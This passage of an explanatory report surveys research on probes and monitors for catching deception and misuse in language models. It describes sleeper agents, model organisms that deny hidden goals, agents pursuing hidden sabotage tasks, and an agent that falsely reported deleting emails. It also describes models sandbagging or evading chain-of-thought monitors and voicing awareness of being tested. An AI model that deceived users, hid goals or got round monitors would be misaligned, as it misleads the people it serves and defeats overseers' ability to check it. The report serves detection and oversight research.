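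### Customers of closed models

Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they couldn't edit the models' activations because customers of closed models don't have access to them. A customer in this position can ask the provider to offer the edit, switch to an open model, or work only with inputs and outputs.

Instructions are an unreliable substitute. In the Japanese study, five models still favoured women after being told to ignore names and gender. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, Gemma 2B's bias more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate. Removing names is more promising, provided the company also tests for proxies for race and gender. For users who can't train the model, *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* proposes a method that states the fairness requirement explicitly instead of relying on the model's own concept of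 bias.

### Why this is easier than deception

A customer can check whether a remedy works without access to the model's activations. The customer submits the same CVs under different names, compares the decisions, and repeats the test with the remedy in place. This doesn't require knowing which applicants deserve an interview, because the test only measures whether the same CV gets the same decision. It also doesn't rely on a direction being labeled correctly. If Karvonen and Marks's race direction had represented something else, the gap would probably have remained after they removed it.

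Deception is harder to test for than bias. A company can test for bias by changing an applicant's name without changing their qualifications, but changing a prompt to remove the model's reason for lying may also change what the model believes. If the company edits a "deception" direction and the model then denies having a hidden goal, the company can't tell from the denial whether the model has become honest or is still lying.

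## How well probes detect deception

If a model denies having a hidden goal, a probe that reads its activations might show whether the denial is a lie. Researchers have tested such probes since 2024, with results ranging from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which examples it was trained on and which lies it is tested on.

### Building a deception probe

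Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research set the pattern for much of the later work in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They took simple statements of fact and presented each to the model as its own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this method, gives the example of a reply that begins "The blue whale is the". Researchers leave out the activations from the end of the reply, so the probe doesn't receive those for the word that makes the statement true or false. The remaining words are identical in both versions, so the probe can tell them apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations.

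The researcher then chooses a layer and a set of tokens to read. The probe gives each token $t$ a score, where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and the average over the $n$ tokens is the score for the reply:

$$s_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

Each of the $N$ training examples has a label $y_i$, which is +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest. Training looks for the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that make this loss as small as possible:

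$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right)$$

A deceptive example with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, while one with a score of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of deceptive examples and lowers those of honest ones.

To decide which scores trigger an alarm, the researcher runs the probe on harmless replies and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. These replies often come from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on situations unlike the training examples, keeping the same threshold.

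Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies that the detector does not flag. A detector that catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so a probe can usually rank lies above honest replies and still score close to 0.5 because its threshold is too high or too low.

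### The first promising results

Anthropic tried a simpler version of the idea in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

Researchers built a probe from only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe used the difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts as a direction. This direction separated prompts that would trigger bad code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its answer.

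The same method found no such separation in the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the sleeper agent, so a high score on this model is weak evidence for the method. On coding questions, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger bad code was the largest source of variation in the activations at some layers. Anthropic warned that its own training might have produced this strong signal, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

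Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the simple paired statements, then tested it on more varied behaviour, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. It reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, which suggested that very different lies might have something in common inside the model. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

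In one of their tests, which used role-play, the probe appeared to catch 96% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later repeated this work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found that the published code didn't match the original paper. The paper describes averaging the scores within each harmless reply before setting the threshold, but the code pooled the scores of all the tokens, which gives a long reply more weight than a short one. When they set the threshold as the original paper describes, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and would have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. The error doesn't affect the AUROC.

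### Different kinds of lie

Later in 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive replies from six settings. They established what a model believed by questioning it in a neutral context. Probes like Apollo's had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing, in many of the settings.

Some of the labels may be wrong, however. In one setting, the model is pressured to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest replies. They don't know how much this affected the results.

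To find out why performance was uneven, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and each of the other three for no more than 3%. The instructions mattered just as much on Llama 3.3 70B.

The probe based on Apollo's original pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. It was almost perfect, at 0.984, on a dataset in which the prompt openly told the model to lie. But on one set of questions from MASK, the honesty benchmark that includes the secret agent prompt, its AUROC was 0.374, which means it scored honest replies higher than lies more often than not.

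The team then wrote pairs of instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single pair raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing a different pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797 and the score on the difficult MASK dataset to 0.697. These last two scores overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because the team chose each pair by its score on the test data. Still, experiments with synthetic data suggested that a company could often choose a suitable pair in advance if it knew which kind of deception to look for. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that companies do this rather than rely on one universal detector.

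They also trained probes directly on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain something that separated the lies from the honest replies. It may have varied between datasets, and some of it may have been incidental to deception, like the question marks that identified harmless requests in the Google DeepMind experiment.

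### Lies and instructions to lie

A more basic weakness of the paired training examples is that they always differ in whether the model has an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) separated the instruction from the lie by using cases where models didn't follow the instruction. When told to give false answers to factual questions, Google's Gemma 3 models gave the right answer in 29% to 41% of cases.

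Kumar then compared how well the probe distinguished honest replies from the successful lies and from the accidental truths, where the model was told to lie but answered correctly. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 for the lies and 0.998 for the truths. When the model had been told to lie, the probe detected correct answers about as well as false ones. Kumar notes that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive, but it could equally be detecting the type of prompt. If a company's sales assistant lied without being told to, there would be no such instruction for the probe to detect.

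Kumar also trained a probe on each of three kinds of deception and tested it on the other two. The table gives the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe detected the kind of deception it was trained on almost perfectly, but most were no better than guessing on the other kinds. Moving the probes to a layer that suited the new kind of deception didn't help. Kumar also tested whether the probes were instead measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word, which might rise when it lies. Removing the effect of that uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

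He concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction. One of his arguments is that a probe did badly when restricted to the one direction in which the activations varied most. This argument is weak because that direction need not be the one that best separates lies from truths, and the failures in the table are better evidence.

The probes for the largest model also fell to chance when it answered in any of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training examples and tested on the other four, and the average AUROC recovered to 0.983. So the signal was still there, but the first probes had learned too narrow a version of it. A company can use the same fix by including its own products' styles and formats in the training data. Kumar's results don't show that this also helps a probe recognise a new kind of lie.

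### Lies that come from training

Most of these experiments used a prompt to get the model to lie, although the sleeper agents and some of the models in Liars' Bench had learned their behaviour in training. A company might worry more about a model that learned in training to conceal something, with no prompt to give it away. Cooney and colleagues therefore wanted to test probes on model organisms, but first they needed some that were really lying. A model that has learned to say "I have no hidden goal" isn't lying unless it believes it has one. The team reviewed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

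So the researchers trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only replies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. One organism has the hidden belief that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates a sentence about going to the bakery into French. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, then denies it in its answer. In situations unlike their training, organisms of this type acted on the belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one.

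The researchers compared three detectors that don't use the model's written reasoning. The first is Apollo's probe. For the second, which they call Did-You-Lie, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, they ask the model 50 unrelated questions after its reply and look for a pattern in how likely it is to say yes or no to each, without using activations. The table gives each detector's median results.

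| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy little better than guessing on lies the model had been trained to tell, although its AUROC was 0.75. The probe had some ability to score these lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary Alpaca replies barely worked for questions about hidden goals. A company that calibrates a probe on everyday traffic could have the same problem when it asks the model about something unusual.

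The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model, with no special training, to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. Apollo's probe did badly here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its difficulty with the organisms came from their training.

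A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers had selected lies that were evident in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, although a weaker signal might be useful in an audit alongside other evidence.

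The results on prompted lies are more encouraging. Across 31 models, from 2 billion parameters to about a trillion, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. If more capable models naturally left fewer signs of lying in their activations, the detectors should have worked less well on them.

### A much larger training set

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported far better results with the FAR.AI dataset of 163,016 transcripts. They trained four kinds of probe on it, each of which reads six layers instead of one. The simplest averages the scores of separate linear probes at each layer. The most elaborate, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines information from all six layers and from every token in the last exchange.

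They usually add a question to the end of a transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and supply the model's answer themselves. The probe scores the transcript once with "Yes" and once with "No", and the final score is the difference:

$$c = s(\text{Yes}) - s(\text{No})$$

If the original reply was a lie, then "Yes" is another lie and "No" is the truth, so the probe might score "Yes" at 0.8 and "No" at 0.3, a difference of 0.5. After an honest reply, it might score "Yes" at 0.4 and "No" at 0.7, a difference of −0.3. If something odd about the conversation raises both scores by 0.2, the difference stays the same.

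The main test used AI agents doing computer work with tools. In some runs, the agents were also instructed to pursue a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for, and the probe had to identify the steps that served that task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

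These AUROC margins are small, but the gap is larger at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a large open model. The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The text monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, and those running on closed commercial models did worse because the providers blocked some requests. Every detector's threshold was also set using the test data, which makes all the detectors look better than they would with thresholds fixed in advance.

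Kumar's objection applies here too, because the agents had instructions to misbehave. But Hollinsworth and colleagues treated an agent's steps as innocent until it began its hidden task, even though the instructions were already present. A probe that only recognised the instructions would have flagged those earlier steps too and scored lower. On BashArena, the added question was specifically about a hidden side task, because more general questions caused false alarms in the long runs. A company would therefore need some idea of what to ask.

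Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report conflicting findings in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, and combining more datasets didn't help. The detectors seemed to learn the surface form of each setting. One trained on models that claim they can't draw with text characters worked well on models that deliberately play bad chess, since both pretend to lack an ability.

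The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hopkins and colleagues changed the model itself instead of training a separate probe, and used only about 5,000 examples in each training run. Their labels were also uncertain, since a check by another model changed about a quarter of them. But their result is a reason to doubt that a large dataset is enough on its own.

### Hidden goals and personas

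Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could detect from the transcript. They used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each organism denied having a goal that it did have and goals that it didn't, and the probe had to distinguish the false denials from the true ones. The axial probe had an AUROC of 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight. Its AUROC was 81% and 83% on the two organisms that hide their knowledge of the user's gender, and 63% on the one that deliberately gives wrong answers to mathematics questions in English.

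The 99.7% figure came from the organism that steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe rarely flagged the model's denials to free-tier users, perhaps because the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that persona. An auditor who tested only the free tier could therefore miss the deception of enterprise customers.

The mathematics organism may have the same problem. Cooney and colleagues found that organisms of this type reasoned about deliberately failing on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions, so the goal is clearly active while they do mathematics, but it may be inactive when someone asks about it. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. This fits their explanation, but the example also makes the task easier because the transcript then includes evidence that contradicts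 the denial.

A company should run a deception probe in the situations where it suspects the model misbehaves, with the same prompts and types of user, and not just in a separate interview. This is difficult when the company doesn't know what triggers the behaviour.

### Why the two studies differ

In the FAR.AI results, the median AUROC rose from 0.75 for both of the earlier probes to 0.908 for the axial probe, which is a large improvement. The improvement looks even larger next to the balanced accuracy of 0.52 that Cooney and colleagues reported for Apollo's probe on organisms of the same kind, but part of that gap comes from comparing different measures. AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have worked.

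The probes and their training also differed. Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on short factual statements and the Did-You-Lie probe on questions about which country a city is in. Each read a single layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 28 families of examples, many of which ended with a question about an earlier reply, similar to the test questions. They also kept only the clearest test cases, which were lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and honest denials that the monitor didn't flag. The probe didn't have access to the reasoning, but this filter probably removed cases in which the model's belief was weak or absent.

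A much simpler method did just as well on these organisms, which is a reason not to give the training data all the credit. The method is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measure how likely it is to admit a lie:

$$r = \log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

This can work even if the model never confesses. Suppose after a lie, the model would say "Yes" with 90% probability and "No" with 10%, which gives a score of −2.2. After an honest reply, the probabilities might be 99% and 1%, which gives a score of −4.6. The lie gets the higher score even though the model would usually claim to be truthful in both cases. Across the eight organisms, the median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the axial probe.

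Simply asking the model has worked elsewhere too. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could identify lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to judge the conversations. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Small models performed close to chance. Some models also confess to things they haven't done. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to hidden behaviours in about 20% of the answers that Cooney and colleagues checked, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

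A company should therefore try asking the model before it builds a probe. Asking requires the probabilities of the model's answers but no activations or training data, so some customers of closed models could do it too. Probes clearly did better in the agent tests, where the best ones caught more harmful steps than asking did at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also did better on some of the smaller models when a hint had led the model to give an answer it didn't believe.

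### What a score below chance means

Several of the failures above were worse than guessing, such as the 0.374 on MASK and the 0.15 in Kumar's table. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training examples can produce such results even if the model hasn't learned to hide the truth from the probe.

One experiment used a game in which the prompt tells the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should give the true number to an ally and the opposite number to a rival. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, they can't tell whether it has learned to track the true number or the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two always match. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer will rank every case backwards, even though it looked perfect in training.

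One version of Gemma 2 9B learned, through rewards, to deceive rivals every time. At its final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, and the first probe had probably been tracking something else.

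The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so separating the truth from the expected answer may not account for the whole difference. The game is also very simple. The prompt states the number, so the probe might just be detecting a copy of it. When the models had to work out the number, none deceived reliably. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same thing caused the earlier failures, but his argument applies whenever two properties always occur together in the training data, as an instruction to lie and a lie usually do in Apollo's method.

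He also found that retraining a probe for a new prompt can make it much less reliable. He gave Llama 3.1 8B several instructions to deceive rivals. A single probe used throughout had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000, while new probes trained for each instruction, again using only allies, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the old probe scored 0.986 with rivals and the new one scored 0.080, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. A company that retrains its probe after changing a prompt, and checks it only on honest conversations, could therefore unknowingly install a detector that works backwards.

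### Unprompted deception in everyday tasks

Most of these tests used instructed lies, games or deliberately altered models. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested for lies closer to those a customer might encounter. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, and added pressure, such as a tool that fails or a notice from someone in authority. Nothing in the tasks told the models to lie. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clean up an inbox but used up its quota of searches and deleted nothing. It then reported that it had deleted all the eligible messages.

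Another model compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had done. In the runs where the judging model could reach a verdict, it found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had misled the user 24.8% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 1.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 never. These labels are based on behaviour, so they don't show whether an agent knew its report was false. Some cases may have been careless claims of success, but a company would want to catch those too.

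The team then tested a probe for explicit false claims on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. Its AUROC was 0.979, about as high as the FAR.AI results on agents. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs, or 7 of the 37. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught them all. Those rates are per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would trigger at least one in more than half of the innocent runs of that length. (The next section covers what such rates mean for a live product.)

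The probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that had done the work. The tested runs came from Gemini, a closed model, so the researchers fed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. Any signal the probe found therefore came from the text as GLM processed it, and couldn't reveal anything that Gemini knew but hadn't written down. This setting is called off-policy because the model whose activations are read didn't produce the text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, says it is an open question whether off-policy lie detectors are practical. If they are, a customer could check a closed model's work with a probe on an open one, though the probe would have to compete with ordinary text monitors that read the same transcript.

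## Running an internal monitor on a live product

Companies already run probes on live traffic, but they use them to catch dangerous requests rather than lies by the model. These misuse detectors flag requests for help with, say, making a chemical weapon or breaking into a network. Anthropic and Google DeepMind described theirs in January 2026, with unusually detailed figures on what an internal monitor costs to run and how often it is wrong.

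### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's earlier system checked only text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's responses, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about harmful and permissible content. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live requests, which limited its use in a product.

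Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a probe in front. It reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text. The final score combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{text}}$$

Suppose the system refuses whenever the combined score is above 0. If the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −2, the combined score is 0.75 and the system refuses. If the text classifier instead gives −4, the combined score is −0.15 and the reply continues, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score.

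The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, and a high score on one token could stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe using its average score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the high score doesn't trigger an alarm.

Their training labels also apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may begin innocently. To avoid penalising the probe for low scores on the innocent part, they weight each token's error by

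$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$. With just two positions scoring −3 and 2, the first gets less than 1% of the weight and the second gets the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B to illustrate how little compute a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer of the model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as a separate monitor would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

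The table compares four designs. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
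| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The lower cost is the clearest result. The last design had one breach in about 198,000 attempts, where the rate of the design above it would predict 1.7, so the difference could be luck. The refusal rate is well below the original system's 0.38%, but Anthropic's later version of that system had a rate of only 0.073%, and both of the other text-only designs refused less than the one with the probe.

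The live figures for the probe system come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic but its decisions did not reach users. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the second classifier.

### Google DeepMind's probes and long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the prompt, so they can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

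Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and simple probes fail on long ones. If ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000. The probe the team selected takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which would be 5 in both prompts. But a longer prompt contains more windows that could score high by accident. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

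| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| Selected probe (windows) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
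| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe learned only from short ones.

Running any of the probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies prompts that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and overlap.

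Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets that include some real user traffic, but they don't measure live performance. The team also warns that its methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Why a dangerous request is easier to detect than a lie

An expert can label a request for attack code by reading it, without knowing what the model believes, because what makes the request dangerous is in the text. A text classifier can do the same at scale, and Cunningham and colleagues used one to label the training examples for their probe. A classifier could not label a model's denial of a hidden goal as honest or deceptive, because the transcript doesn't contain the evidence.

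The model also has to process a request to answer it, so its activations very likely represent what the user wants, but it may have no consistent representation of its own replies as lies. A reviewer can judge a flagged request by reading it, but has only the model's words and a score to go on when the monitor flags a denial.

Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their misuse labels are also wrong, and the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions, which differ from requests for help with attacks mainly in purpose. But these are ordinary labelling problems that more expert time can reduce. The production results show that a company can run a probe cheaply on all its traffic, but they don't show whether a probe for lies would have tolerable error rates there.

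### A million steps a day

The first section showed that most alarms are false when the behaviour is rare. On a live product, someone also has to review them all. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million steps a day and 100 of them are bad, for example because the agent falsely reports that it finished a task. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the bad steps and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of steps that are bad, the share of alarms that are true is

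$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

About one alarm in 112 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes 841 hours, or a full working day for about 105 people.

Suppose a second check examines only the flagged steps, has the same error rates, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It confirms 81 of the 90 true alarms (90%), so it misses nine more real cases, and it wrongly confirms about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms (1%). Nearly half the remaining alarms are real, and two people can review them all.

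The improvement depends almost entirely on the two checks being independent. They might both flag the same innocent steps, for instance because both react to passwords and file deletions in routine maintenance work. The table assumes that the second check confirms 90% of true alarms, except in the last row.

| Second check | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
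| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Independent of the first | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Repeats 10% of the first check's false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Repeats 50% of them | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Exact copy of the first | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A small overlap does most of the damage. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' false alarms, the chance that both flag an innocent step is

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

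If two checks each have a false-alarm rate $f$ of 1%, a correlation of only 0.09 between their false alarms raises the chance that both are wrong at once from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Ten times as many false alarms get through, although most people would probably call checks with so low a correlation unrelated.

A company that can't tolerate misses might raise an alarm when either check flags a step. If the checks' errors are independent, this would catch 99 of the 100 bad steps but raise 19,898 false alarms. If both checks miss the same ten bad steps, it would still catch only 90.

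There is some evidence that a probe and a text classifier err more independently than two text classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. But they calculated the correlations on attempted attacks, so the correlations mostly show whether the monitors miss the same attacks. A company has to use its own innocent traffic to measure how often the monitors raise the same false alarms.

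The live figures suggest that a second stage can filter out most of the first stage's alarms. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse 500. The number of harmful exchanges among those 500 is unknown, so 0.05% is a refusal rate, not a false-positive rate.

### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

For agents, the obvious tool to combine with a probe is a text monitor, which usually reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI's post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor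 with 90% recall that correctly passes 99% of innocent cases scores 0.89, while random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that saw the reasoning but not the actions scored significantly higher than monitors that saw only the actions.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. In March 2026, that seemed a fairly safe assumption. OpenAI had begun to test whether models could control their written reasoning, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in long reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

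This changed within six months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

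OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But Astra also scored lower on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The technology news site The Stack reports that a review by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed.

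Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue at OpenAI as models grow more capable. They looked at how well models reason without writing anything and how well models control what they write, though they call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Better basic text prediction and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control. The effect of reinforcement learning isn't settled, because the study that The Decoder covered found that one form of it greatly reduced control.

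In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raises a related concern about thoughts that a model may not write down. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A text monitor can detect suspicion that the model voices, but Anthropic also looked inside the model, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judging model concluded from internal readouts that Mythos's awareness of the test was connected to a choice it made, compared with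 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

That figure doesn't show how much of the awareness went unwritten, and cheema complains that the system card is unclearly worded and gives little idea of how the awareness changed behaviour. The figure does show why a developer would want a second source of evidence. A model produces activations whether or not it writes its reasoning down, so a developer can use a probe even when the text reveals nothing. The probe may still be wrong, given the mixed results on trained lies in the previous section.

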